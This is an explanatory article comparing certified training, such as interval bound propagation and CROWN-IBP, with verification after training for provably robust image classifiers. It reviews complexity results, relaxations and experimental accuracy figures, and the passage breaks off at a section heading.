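# Certified training versus verification after training: two routes to provably robust neural networks

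## What a robustness proof is, and the two ways to obtain one

An image classifier takes in an image's pixel values, computes a score for each class it can recognise, and returns the class with the highest score. Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose weights are learned from labelled examples. Changing every pixel by an amount too small for the eye to notice, with the direction of each change carefully chosen, can often turn a network's correct answer into a confident wrong one. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example.

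Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues recounted in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) that many defences against such images withstood one kind of attack but failed against a stronger one. Some researchers therefore turned to mathematical proofs that no attack limited to changes up to a stated size can alter the network's answer on a given image.

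There are two ways to get such a proof. One is to train the network so that a proof method that needs little compute succeeds on it, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images. The other is to train the network without trying to make it easier to prove robust, then apply a tighter method that needs more compute.

### The verification problem

A proof needs a precise claim. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, observes that it is extremely hard to define formally when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who could do it would probably not need the network. Robustness avoids this problem by starting from one image that a person has already labelled and requiring only that the network give all nearby images the same label.

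"Nearby" means inside a perturbation set. For an image x and a perturbation radius ε, the usual set is

C(x) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i }.

This is a box around x, also called an ℓ∞ ball. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, a radius of 8/255 lets each pixel value move by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The box contains too many points to check one by one, since it has one dimension per pixel value, which means 784 dimensions for MNIST (the standard set of handwritten digits) and 3,072 for CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs in ten classes).

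Write f for the network's scores (its logits) and y for the correct class. The margin of y over another class j at the point x′ is f_y(x′) − f_j(x′), and the network is right at x′ when all these margins are positive. Verification therefore comes down to a minimisation, which De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, writes in essentially this form:

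m\* = the minimum, over all x′ in C(x) and all j ≠ y, of f_y(x′) − f_j(x′).

If m\* is above zero, the network is robust at x. Some papers state the same problem with the sign flipped, as a search for the largest violation.

Any x′ that an attacker tries has a margin of at least m\*, so a single negative margin shows that the network is not robust on that box. A proof requires a positive lower bound on m\*. The bound need not equal m\*, which makes it possible to prove robustness with little computation. Each attack or proof applies to only one image and its box, so researchers repeat the process over a test set and count the results.

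### Three accuracies, and where the loss comes from

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly. Attack accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a named attack. Certified accuracy, which many papers call verified accuracy, is the share for which a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation changes the correct label. On the same images they always fall in this order:

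certified ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ attack ≤ clean.

The true figure is usually unknown. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the image step by step in the direction that most increases the network's error and moves any pixel that leaves the box back to its edge. PGD can fail to find an image that fools the network even when one exists. Gowal and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on an image of an "eight" at ε = 0.1, running 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts, and found nothing that fooled it. Exhaustive search then found an image in the same box that the network classifies as a "two".

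The whole drop from clean to certified accuracy splits into two parts:

clean − certified = (clean − attack) + (attack − certified).

The difference between clean and attack accuracy measures demonstrated vulnerability. The difference between attack and certified accuracy is the share of images that no attack has broken but nobody has proved safe. Two networks in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) show how differently the loss of accuracy can be divided between these two gaps. Both are small fully connected networks of roughly 1,000 neurons, tested on 500 MNIST images at ε = 0.1. Earlier researchers had trained one on a linear-programming (LP) bound so that an LP verifier would succeed on it. The other had only adversarial training, which uses perturbed images found by an attack.

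| Network | Clean | Attack (PGD) | Certified (LP) | Clean − attack | Attack − certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on an LP bound | 92.8% | 81.2% | 79.4% | 11.6 points | 1.8 points |
| Adversarially trained | 98.4% | 93.4% | 26.6% | 5.0 points | 66.8 points |

In empirical tests, the adversarially trained network is more accurate on clean images and harder to attack, but the LP verifier leaves 66.8% of the images undecided. PGD may have missed attacks on these images, or the LP method may have been too weak to prove them robust. The weakness of the LP method turned out to explain nearly all of them. When Dathathri and colleagues applied a semidefinite relaxation, which gives tighter bounds but takes more computation, certified accuracy on the same weights rose to 91.0%, leaving 2.4% of the images undecided.

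The split describes the loss within one network. Neither part includes the accuracy lost by training the network differently, which is 5.6 points on clean images for the LP-trained network.

Certified accuracy also depends on both the network and the verifier. A network trained on the bound of one proof method tends to be provable only by that method. Gowal and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by measuring every network with an exact solver. They allowed it ten minutes per image, fell back on an LP bound when time ran out, and counted the image as attackable if that failed too. Certified accuracy measured this way is a lower bound on the network's true robust accuracy, and a faster computer can raise it.

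### Why the exact answer is expensive

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a complete verifier as one that computes m\* exactly. An incomplete verifier computes only a lower bound on m\*, and if that bound is negative, the property may or may not hold.

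The difficulty comes from the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The networks in this literature mostly alternate it with weighted sums. Suppose that, over the whole perturbation box, the sum z entering some neuron stays between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the neuron copies z, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. Both cases are linear and easy to handle. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, because it is on for some allowed images and off for others.

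If we fix the on/off state of every unstable neuron, the network becomes linear, and linear programming can find the minimum margin quickly. But with k unstable neurons, we may have to check 2ᵏ patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that straightforward encodings run into this exponential growth in practice as well as in theory.

They also argued that no algorithm is likely to escape it in general. Deciding whether any input in one set has an output in another is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve fast. The argument works by turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. In 3-SAT, one must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of three terms contains at least one true term. A single ReLU can compute a clause. If the terms q₁, q₂, q₃ are each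 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 when any term is true and 0 otherwise. The sum of the clause outputs can reach the number of clauses exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Katz and colleagues' original NP-completeness proof had gaps. Network inputs are real numbers, so the proof used a small gadget that was supposed to admit only inputs close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that it admits every input between 0 and 1. Their replacement gadget computes |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof, the claim that a solution always has a short certificate. A real-valued input may take unboundedly many digits to write down, so they used the on/off pattern of the neurons as the certificate. It follows that the problem is solvable in polynomial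 time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Without that limit, the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with a single layer and a single output.

Strictly, the NP-complete problem is finding a violation. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-hard. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove this in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* for networks with two layers and one output, on any input set that contains an open region, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs rather than the shape of the input set. Anyone can check a claimed adversarial example by running the network once, but no comparably short check works for every claim of robustness.

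All of these results treat weights and inputs as exact numbers, but real computers round them. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites work by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer on networks evaluated in finite-width arithmetic. For these networks, verification against bit-level specifications is PSPACE-complete, which most theorists believe is harder still.

Verification can be easier in practice than the worst case suggests. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system made up of 45 networks, even though each network has 300 ReLUs and so up to 2³⁰⁰ activation patterns. Difficulty also depends on training. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) point to an exact solver that ran fast on networks trained with an LP-based bound but much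 more slowly on normally trained ones.

### Two cheap bounds

Incomplete verifiers avoid the 2ᵏ patterns by relaxation, which replaces the set of outputs the network can reach with a larger, simpler set that contains it. If even the worst point in the larger set has a positive margin, the proof is complete.

The cheapest relaxation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which keeps one lower and one upper bound for each neuron and nothing else. Gowal and colleagues store each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. A layer that computes Wx + b turns them into

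μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. The new interval runs from μ′ − r′ to μ′ + r′. A ReLU then maps the interval [l, u] to [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice. One refinement comes free of charge: since the margin is itself a weighted sum of the last layer's scores, one can merge the two sums into one before taking the bound, which avoids a needless loss at the end.

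Intervals lose track of the fact that neurons share inputs. The LP relaxation keeps it. The weighted sums stay in the problem as exact equations, and only the unstable ReLUs give way to something simpler. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, proposed three inequalities for the output a of a neuron whose input z lies between l and u:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

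The permitted region is a triangle. Its two lower sides are the ReLU itself, and its upper side is the straight line joining the ReLU's values at l and u. The excess is greatest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle includes every value up to −ul/(u − l), so a wider range between l and u makes the approximation looser. Ehlers first computed l and u with interval arithmetic, then tightened them by solving further linear programs.

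This triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU over its input range. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the resulting LP relaxation to optimality for networks trained in various ways. The radius at which PGD first succeeded was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the largest radius the LP could certify. Because the LP was already solved to optimality, a better solver cannot close this gap. The tightest convex relaxation of the whole network would close it, but *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) notes that solving it is no easier than the original problem.

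### A network that is robust and that both bounds fail to certify

Take two inputs x₁ and x₂, each free to move in [−1, 1], and the margin

m = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The two sums are z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Both range over [−2, 2], so both neurons are unstable and there are four patterns to check.

- Both on: m = 2.5 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.5.
- Only the z₁ neuron on: m = 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, at least 0.5.
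- Only the z₂ neuron on: m = 2.5 − x₁ + x₂, at least 0.5.
- Both off: m = 2.5.

The true minimum is 0.5, reached for instance at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. The network is robust.

The interval bound starts from inputs with centre 0 and radius 1, so each sum has centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2. Each ReLU maps [−2, 2] to [0, 2]. In the worst case both outputs equal 2, and the bound is 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. This worst case cannot happen, because z₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and z₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

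For the LP bound, put l = −2 and u = 2 into the upper side of the triangle. It becomes a ≤ 2(z + 2)/4 = z/2 + 1. Adding the two neurons gives

a₁ + a₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3,

because x₂ cancels. The bound is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. Keeping the shared inputs has recovered a full point over the interval bound, and the remaining error comes from the triangles alone. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 each neuron really outputs 1, and the triangle lets it output 1.5.

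The exact value is 0.5, the LP bound is −0.5, and the interval bound is −1.5. A test image with this margin would count towards attack accuracy but not towards certified accuracy under either bound.

### Changing the network or changing the bound

There are two ways to obtain a proof for the toy network. The first is to change the network. If the single neuron ReLU(2x₁) replaces the pair, the interval calculation gives 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, which is exact. But this also changes the function. At x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, the margin rises from 1.5 to 2.5 because the new network ignores x₂, so it loses any information in x₂ that the task needed.

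The other way is to keep the weights fixed and compute tighter bounds. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* bounds a ReLU using the weighted sum that feeds it and the range of each input to that sum, whereas the triangle relaxation uses only the range of the total. In this example, the tighter method gives ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. The two right-hand sides add up to 2, so the margin is at least 0.5 and the proof succeeds. A proof is unlikely to come this easily on a real network, where a tighter bound generally takes much more computation.

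Certified training alters the network systematically by putting a computed bound on the worst case into the training loss, so that the weights adapt to the proof method. The alternative is to verify what Dathathri and colleagues call verification-agnostic networks, which are trained normally or adversarially with nothing added to make them easier to verify. De Palma reported in February 2026 that verifiers still cannot certify adversarially trained networks in reasonable time, despite years of better algorithms, and that certified training still considerably reduces standard accuracy.

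Dathathri and colleagues give three reasons to work with networks that are hard to verify, even though certified training already delivers proofs. The most obvious is that developers who leave the proof until after training can use whatever method produces the most robust network in practice, even if the result is hard to verify. This advantage depends on how good the verifier is. If it can't prove the network robust, developers are back where the field began, with high accuracy under attack but no proof.

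Their next reason, more mundane and perhaps harder to answer, is that production systems often have highly specific training pipelines that nobody can easily modify. A team that cannot change how its model is trained cannot use certified training, however well it works, so verification afterwards is its only option.

The remaining reason concerns the property to prove. A box around an image is easy to define, but it describes changes in lighting or a person's skin tone poorly. Researchers have modelled such changes with a generative network, which turns movements in a small space of hidden variables into realistic changes to the picture. The proof then has to cover the generator as well as the classifier. Certified training of the classifier does not make the generator easier to verify, because the generator was trained without verification in mind. One could try to train the generator for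 verification too, but this would presumably make its images less realistic, and the guarantee would then be less relevant to the changes it was meant to cover.

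## Training with interval bounds: DeepMind's 2018 experiment

Certified training has to compute a bound for every training image on every pass through the data, so a bound that is fast enough for a one-off check can be far too slow for training. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, must also be able to improve the bound. By 2018 several groups had trained networks this way, mostly with bounds tighter than intervals. Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind used intervals alone and got better results in most of their tests.

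### The tighter bounds that came first

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter showed how to turn any lower bound on the margins into a training loss. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which we can write in terms of the margin m_j of the correct class over each other class j:

ℓ = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_j)), summed over all j ≠ y.

This loss falls whenever a margin rises. If we replace the margins with lower bounds that hold across the whole perturbation box, we get an upper bound on the worst-case loss in the box, which training can then reduce.

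Wong and Kolter computed their bound using the LP relaxation. Every linear program has a companion problem called its dual, and any admissible solution of the dual, even a suboptimal one, gives a valid bound on the original. They could therefore calculate one dual solution by formula instead of running a solver. The formula needs a lower and an upper limit for each hidden neuron. Finding these limits takes most of the computation, because the method treats each hidden neuron as if it were the network's output and works back from it to the pixels. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) estimate that this takes about L × n ordinary passes for a network of L layers with n neurons each.

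Wong and co-workers later reduced this computation by estimating part of it with random projections. Even with that shortcut, Gowal and colleagues needed two minutes per epoch (one pass through the training images) to train a small MNIST network, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training. They could not scale the method to the largest network in their experiment.

Other groups tried different bounds. Raghunathan and co-workers used a semidefinite relaxation, but only on small two-layer networks. Dvijotham and co-workers kept the neuron limits fixed and trained a second network to choose good dual solutions. Mirman and co-workers passed geometric shapes, including plain boxes, through the network. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, credit them with the first certifiably robust network trained with interval bounds. Gowal and colleagues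 disputed the conclusion, drawn from this work, that good certified accuracy requires a tight, computationally demanding bound.

### Building a loss from intervals

The method starts with the interval pass described earlier. Storing each interval as a centre and a radius requires two matrix multiplications per layer, instead of four for separate lower and upper limits. The rule for ReLU also works for any other activation that never decreases, such as tanh or the sigmoid.

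Merging the margin into the last layer can decide whether a proof succeeds. Suppose the final hidden neurons have the ranges 1 ≤ h₁ ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ h₂ ≤ 1, the correct class scores 3h₁ + h₂, and a rival class scores 2h₁. Bounding the scores separately gives at least 3 for the correct class and at most 4 for the rival, which guarantees only that the margin is at least −1. But this calculation uses h₁ = 1 for one score and h₁ = 2 for the other. Subtracting the scores first gives a margin of h₁ + h₂, which is always at least 1, so the proof succeeds.

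Gowal and colleagues then build a set of worst-case logits, in which the correct class gets the lowest score its bound allows and every other class gets the highest. With the merged last layer, one can equivalently give the correct class a score of zero and each rival the negative of its lowest possible margin. Usually no single image in the box produces all these scores at once, but that only makes the test stricter. The training loss combines ordinary and worst-case performance:

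L = κ · ℓ(actual logits, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(worst-case logits at radius ε, y).

Here κ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of ordinary classification. Since the interval calculation consists of weighted sums, absolute values and ReLUs, gradient descent works on it as it does on a normal network. Training can reduce the second term by making the network classify more confidently or by narrowing the intervals.

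Early in training, the intervals are so wide that the second term does little to guide learning. Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with ordinary training, setting κ = 1 and ε = 0. They then raise the radius ε and lower κ linearly, trying final κ values of ½ and 0 and keeping the better result. On CIFAR-10, the first 5,000 of the 100,000 steps are ordinary training, the next 50,000 raise the radius, and the last 45,000 use the final radius. This final radius is often larger than the one used for testing, by 10% on CIFAR-10 and by more on MNIST, because this improves generalisation.

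Raising ε gradually was essential. Without this, no MNIST network trained for ε = 0.4 got above 11.35% accuracy, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. The other choices helped less, and mattered most for small networks. Over ten runs, merging the last layer and using cross-entropy in place of an earlier loss raised the small network's median certified accuracy from 69.9% to 75.1%, and the large network's from 81.7% to 83.7%.

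Because the interval pass requires little computation, an epoch on the small MNIST network took only 3.5 seconds, compared with 8.5 for adversarial training with seven attack steps. The full CIFAR-10 run still needed a lot of computation because it lasted 3,200 epochs on 32 cores of Google's tensor processing units.

### Results and the price in clean accuracy

The experiment used three convolutional networks with about 8,300, 47,000 and 230,000 hidden neurons. Gowal and colleagues trained each one normally, adversarially and with interval bounds, and also trained the two smaller ones with Wong and co-workers' method. They checked the networks on whole test sets with the exact mixed-integer programming solver described earlier.

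Gowal and colleagues reported verified error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy. Compared with the best earlier figures they cited, interval training reduced it from 3.67% to 2.23% on MNIST at ε = 0.1, from 19.32% to 8.05% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, and from 78.22% to 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Some of the improvement at ε = 0.1 came from better checking and retraining, since Wong and co-workers' method reached 3.01% when Gowal and colleagues ran it themselves and applied the exact solver.

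The accuracies below come from the same experiment and a separate one on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. "Interval" means trained with the interval loss.

| Test set and ε | Clean, normal | Clean, adversarial | Clean, interval | Attack, adversarial | Attack, interval | Certified, interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.35% | 99.41% | 98.94% | 98.66% | 97.89% | 97.77% |
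| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.35% | 99.30% | 98.34% | 96.27% | 93.88% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.34% | 84.46% | 70.16% | 57.99% | 54.91% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 83.34% | 79.67% | 49.49% | 24.05% | 34.77% | 32.04% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 51.16% | 48.48% | 15.96% | 29.97% | 9.12% | 6.13% |

On MNIST, interval training lowered clean accuracy by about one point or less compared with normal training. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, it lowered clean accuracy by 34 points, and the network misclassified about half of the unaltered images. The first-layer filters of the robust networks were extremely sparse, which Gowal and colleagues took as a sign that interval training strongly limits a network's capacity. Larger networks can make up for some of this, but their intervals are also more likely to explode early in training.

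At 8/255 the interval-trained network was also more accurate under attack than the adversarially trained one, by more than ten percentage points. Gowal and colleagues warn that this advantage holds only for the network sizes they tried, so certified training may not be better in general when proofs are not needed. The best published adversarially trained network had 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% accuracy under a 20-step attack. Gowal and colleagues' large network had 39.9% accuracy under an attack of the same length.

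The ImageNet network mainly showed that a proof was possible at that scale. Interval training certified 6.13% of the images, compared with 0.1% for a network that always gives the same answer. The network had 1.8 million hidden neurons, too many for the exact solver, so the 6.13% figure relies on interval bounds alone. At CIFAR-10's smaller radius, 2/255, interval training did not beat the earlier record of 53.89%, set by Wong and co-workers.

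The main CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 depended on an extra adversarial training loss that is absent from the formula above, according to Zhang and colleagues, whose team included Gowal and another of the 2018 authors. Without that loss, certified accuracy falls from 32.04% to 27.09%, and the gain over Wong and co-workers' method falls from 10.3 points to 5.3. Dvijotham and co-workers had reported 26.67% at a slightly smaller radius of 0.03, so training with intervals alone was barely ahead of the best earlier work on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues' rerun matched the original results.

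### How tight the intervals become

Intervals gave hopelessly loose bounds on the toy network in the previous section, so it is surprising that they can certify anything in a network with hundreds of thousands of neurons. To see how much they missed, Gowal and colleagues took their interval-trained networks and compared the certified accuracy from intervals alone with the figure from the exact solver and its fallback. Attack accuracy gives a ceiling on the true value:

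| Interval-trained network | Certified by intervals | Certified by solver | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 97.08% | 97.77% | 97.89% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 91.79% | 91.95% | 93.88% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 44.12% | 50.02% | 54.91% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 31.56% | 32.04% | 34.77% |

The solver sometimes runs out of time, so its agreement with the interval bounds does not by itself prove that they are tight. But the attack results limit how far the bounds can understate true robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the gap is at most 3.2 points at 8/255 and at most 10.8 points at 2/255, where the solver recovered 5.9 of those points.

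Gowal and colleagues also trained a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons on a toy problem with 13 points in a square. During training, they sampled the outputs the network could reach from the box around one of the points. The output box given by the interval bounds was much larger than the sampled region at first and shrank towards it as training went on.

They did not make the same numerical comparison for networks trained normally or adversarially. For nearly all of these networks, even the solver and its LP fallback proved nothing useful within the time limit. For example, the adversarially trained MNIST network kept 98.66% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.1 but had no useful certificate. Zhang and colleagues do report that interval bounds are very loose on both untrained and normally trained networks. They also found that the average difference between interval bounds and a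 tighter linear bound fell from a large value to nearly zero during interval training.

A network trained with interval bounds may still be hard to verify with other methods. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer network on MNIST this way and checked it at ε = 0.3 with three bounds. Interval bounds certified 89.3% of the images. CROWN, a linear bound that is usually much tighter than interval bounds, certified 34.7%, and Wong and Kolter's bound certified 2.2%.

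CROWN does not always give a tighter bound than intervals. It bounds each unstable ReLU with one straight line above and one below, and the lower line may be a = z. When z is negative, that line allows a negative output, which a ReLU never produces and the interval rule excludes. The full LP relaxation avoids this because it keeps both a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z.

### Steadier and shorter training

Gowal and colleagues had suggested using a tighter relaxation early in training, when the intervals are loosest. Zhang and colleagues did this with CROWN-IBP. A forward pass computes interval limits for all the hidden neurons, and a backward pass then uses those limits to compute a linear bound on the final margins. Because the backward pass starts from the output classes and not from every hidden neuron, it takes about as much computation as one ordinary pass per class, or ten passes on CIFAR-10.

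The worst-case part of the loss uses a weighted average of the two margins:

(1 − β) · interval margin + β · CROWN-IBP margin.

Both are valid lower bounds, so their weighted average is valid too. In most experiments β falls from 1 to 0 as the radius grows, so training relies on the linear bound until the interval bounds are tight enough to use alone. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the best certified accuracy was 33.1%, compared with 29.2% for the best rerun of plain interval training.

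At 2/255, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout, because Wong and co-workers' tighter relaxation had done better than intervals at small radii. CROWN-IBP reached 54.0% certified and 71.5% clean accuracy. Wong and co-workers had reported nearly the same certified accuracy, 53.9%, but lower clean accuracy, 68.3%. At larger radii, Zhang and colleagues found that linear relaxations over-regularise the network. When they trained a small MNIST network with Wong and co-workers' method, the weights in one layer stopped growing and then began to shrink as ε passed about 0.2, while the verified error rose. They suspect that the optimiser was tightening the bound by making the weights smaller.

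Another remedy is to penalise wide intervals directly. In *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues added such a penalty for the hidden layers and reported comparable or better results in fewer iterations.

Shi and colleagues traced the long schedules to two causes, the first of which is present before training even begins. If a layer has n inputs per neuron and random weights W centred on zero, the average interval width changes from one layer to the next by a factor of

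(n / 2) × the average of |W|.

The half appears because a ReLU removes half of the width on average. Under Xavier initialisation, a standard way to choose the starting weights, each layer multiplies the width by √n / 4, so a layer with 32,768 inputs makes the intervals 45 times wider. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π) / n, which makes the factor exactly 1.

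The other cause is that interval training tends to switch neurons off. A neuron that outputs zero for every allowed image has an interval of zero width, which helps the bound, but it carries no information, and a network with too many such neurons loses capacity. Shi and colleagues countered this by applying batch normalisation, which rescales and recentres the values entering each ReLU, to every layer, where earlier work had left some layers out. They also added two temporary penalties while ε was rising, one on intervals that grow too wide and one on an imbalance between neurons that are always on and neurons that are always off.

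The table compares CIFAR-10 results at a perturbation radius of 8/255, all certified with interval bounds alone. The figures from Shi and colleagues are averages over five runs, and the others are single results.

| Training | Epochs | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, with the extra adversarial loss | 3,200 | 49.5% | 31.6% |
| Plain intervals, rerun by Zhang and colleagues (final κ = ½) | 3,200 | 51.0% | 27.3% |
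| Plain intervals, rerun by Zhang and colleagues (final κ = 0) | 3,200 | 41.6% | 29.2% |
| CROWN-IBP, best certified result | 3,200 | 46.0% | 33.1% |
| Plain intervals with full batch normalisation, rerun by Shi and colleagues | 160 | 46.2% | 33.0% |
| Shi and colleagues' full method | 160 | 48.3% | 34.4% |

The full method took about 2.6 hours on one graphics card. Shi and colleagues estimate that the original schedule would take 45 card-hours on a slightly different network. Their best single run certified 35.0%. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, they certified 17.6% at ε = 1/255 after 80 epochs, compared with an earlier best of 15.9% after 800.

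Much of the improvement came from batch normalisation. When Shi and colleagues trained with plain intervals for 160 epochs and no normalisation, they certified 30.6%. Normalising every layer raised this to 33.0%, more than the original 3,200-epoch run achieved with its extra adversarial loss. Their new starting weights slightly reduced the average when used alone, but improved the result when combined with the two penalties.

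The reruns also make it harder to say how much CROWN-IBP helped. In Shi and colleagues' 160-epoch comparison, a faster version of it certified 30.3%, less than plain intervals with the same normalisation. They note that it usually needs a longer schedule, so this does not contradict the 2019 result, but the ranking evidently depends on training length.

All these scores are historical, and the comparisons between them are rough. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that researchers had often tuned these methods poorly, and that comparing one setting per method can be misleading because each setting balances clean and certified accuracy differently. For example, Zhang and colleagues' CROWN-IBP network had 54.5% clean and 30.5% certified accuracy with the final κ at ½. Keeping κ at 0 throughout training raised certified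 accuracy by less than three points and lowered clean accuracy by more than eight.

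## Why the loosest bounds train best, and why accuracy falls

Training on a tighter relaxation often produces worse networks, even though a tighter relaxation usually proves more images robust on a network whose weights are fixed. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks on five different relaxations, using the same relaxation for training and for the final proofs each time.

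Three of the five bounds (intervals, CROWN, and Wong and Kolter's) appeared in the previous section. The CROWN-IBP version here uses the linear bound throughout training instead of switching to intervals. The new bound, hBox, uses intervals for unstable ReLUs and exact equations for everything else. The table gives results for a small convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.3. Jovanović and colleagues measured tightness as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, using a normally trained copy of the network, so higher numbers mean tighter bounds.

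| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified after training on it | Jumps as weights change | Highly sensitive to weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | no | no |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | yes | no |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | yes | yes |
| Wong and Kolter | 3.00 | 69.8% | no | yes |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | yes | yes |

Across four datasets, intervals performed best in five of six comparisons. The exception was a fully connected network on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), where CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% and intervals 40.4%.

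The hBox result shows that the problem must lie in training. hBox is provably tighter than intervals on every network, so it can certify any weights that intervals can. Checking the interval-trained weights with hBox would have given at least 86.8%, but training with hBox failed to find weights that good.

This argument does not cover CROWN, which can be looser than intervals on an interval-trained network, so some of CROWN's poor score could come from the final check. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) removed this problem by checking every network with the same complete verifier. Interval training still gave higher certified accuracy on a small three-layer network, but the lead depended on the radius. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, interval training reached 77.2% and CROWN training 66.7%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255,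 the figures were 37.7% and 36.7%.

### Bounds that jump or bend as the weights change

A verifier needs a tight bound for one set of weights. Training also needs the bound to change predictably when the weights change, because gradient descent computes each step from the slope at the current weights.

CROWN's bound can jump when the network changes only slightly. One example is a network with a single weight w that outputs ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1. For any w between −1 and 1, the smallest output is 1, and the interval bound is exactly that. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a straight line relating its output a to its input z. It uses a = 0 if the input range extends at least as far below zero as above, and a = z otherwise. As w rises past zero, CROWN switches lines and its bound drops from 1 to 0. The bound is flat just before the jump, so the gradient does not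 reflect the coming drop. hBox also jumps, but because it replaces an interval with an exact equation when a neuron becomes stable.

Wong and Kolter's bound never jumps, but it can bend sharply. Jovanović and colleagues moved the first layer's weights a distance δ along the gradient and wrote the final bound as a function of δ. With intervals, this function consists of straight pieces. With Wong and Kolter's bound or CROWN, it is a ratio of polynomials, because the slope of the line above each unstable ReLU, u/(u − l), itself depends on the weights. The degree of the polynomials grows with every layer. By their formula, it is at most 60,000 for a network with three layers of weights and 100 neurons in each. Functions of this kind can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

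Sungyoon Lee and co-workers gave a related explanation based on the smoothness of the loss, meaning how much its value varies along the training path. Jovanović and colleagues object that Lee's theory assumes a loss without jumps, so it does not cover hBox, CROWN or CROWN-IBP. Both accounts still attribute the problem to the loss surface. Balauca and colleagues plotted the losses of an adversarially trained network along one direction in weight space, and found that the CROWN and CROWN-IBP losses were jagged while the interval loss was smooth.

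Comparing five relaxations on two yes-or-no properties gives only weak evidence for a causal claim. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Jovanović and colleagues modified interval training by widening every interval by a fixed amount before each ReLU, which loosens the bound but keeps it continuous. They then built strictly tighter versions of this loosened bound that jump as the weights change. At one setting, the continuous version certified 73.4% of MNIST images. A tighter version with few jumps certified 78.3%, and one with very many jumps certified 11.3%, the score of a network that has learned nothing. Tighter bounds therefore help training, but enough discontinuities can cancel the benefit.

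Attempts to repair the existing relaxations by changing the lines that bound each ReLU did not produce one that outperformed intervals. Removing CROWN's switch between lower lines, for example, introduced a new jump elsewhere and made the bound slightly looser.

### Why tight intervals restrict a network

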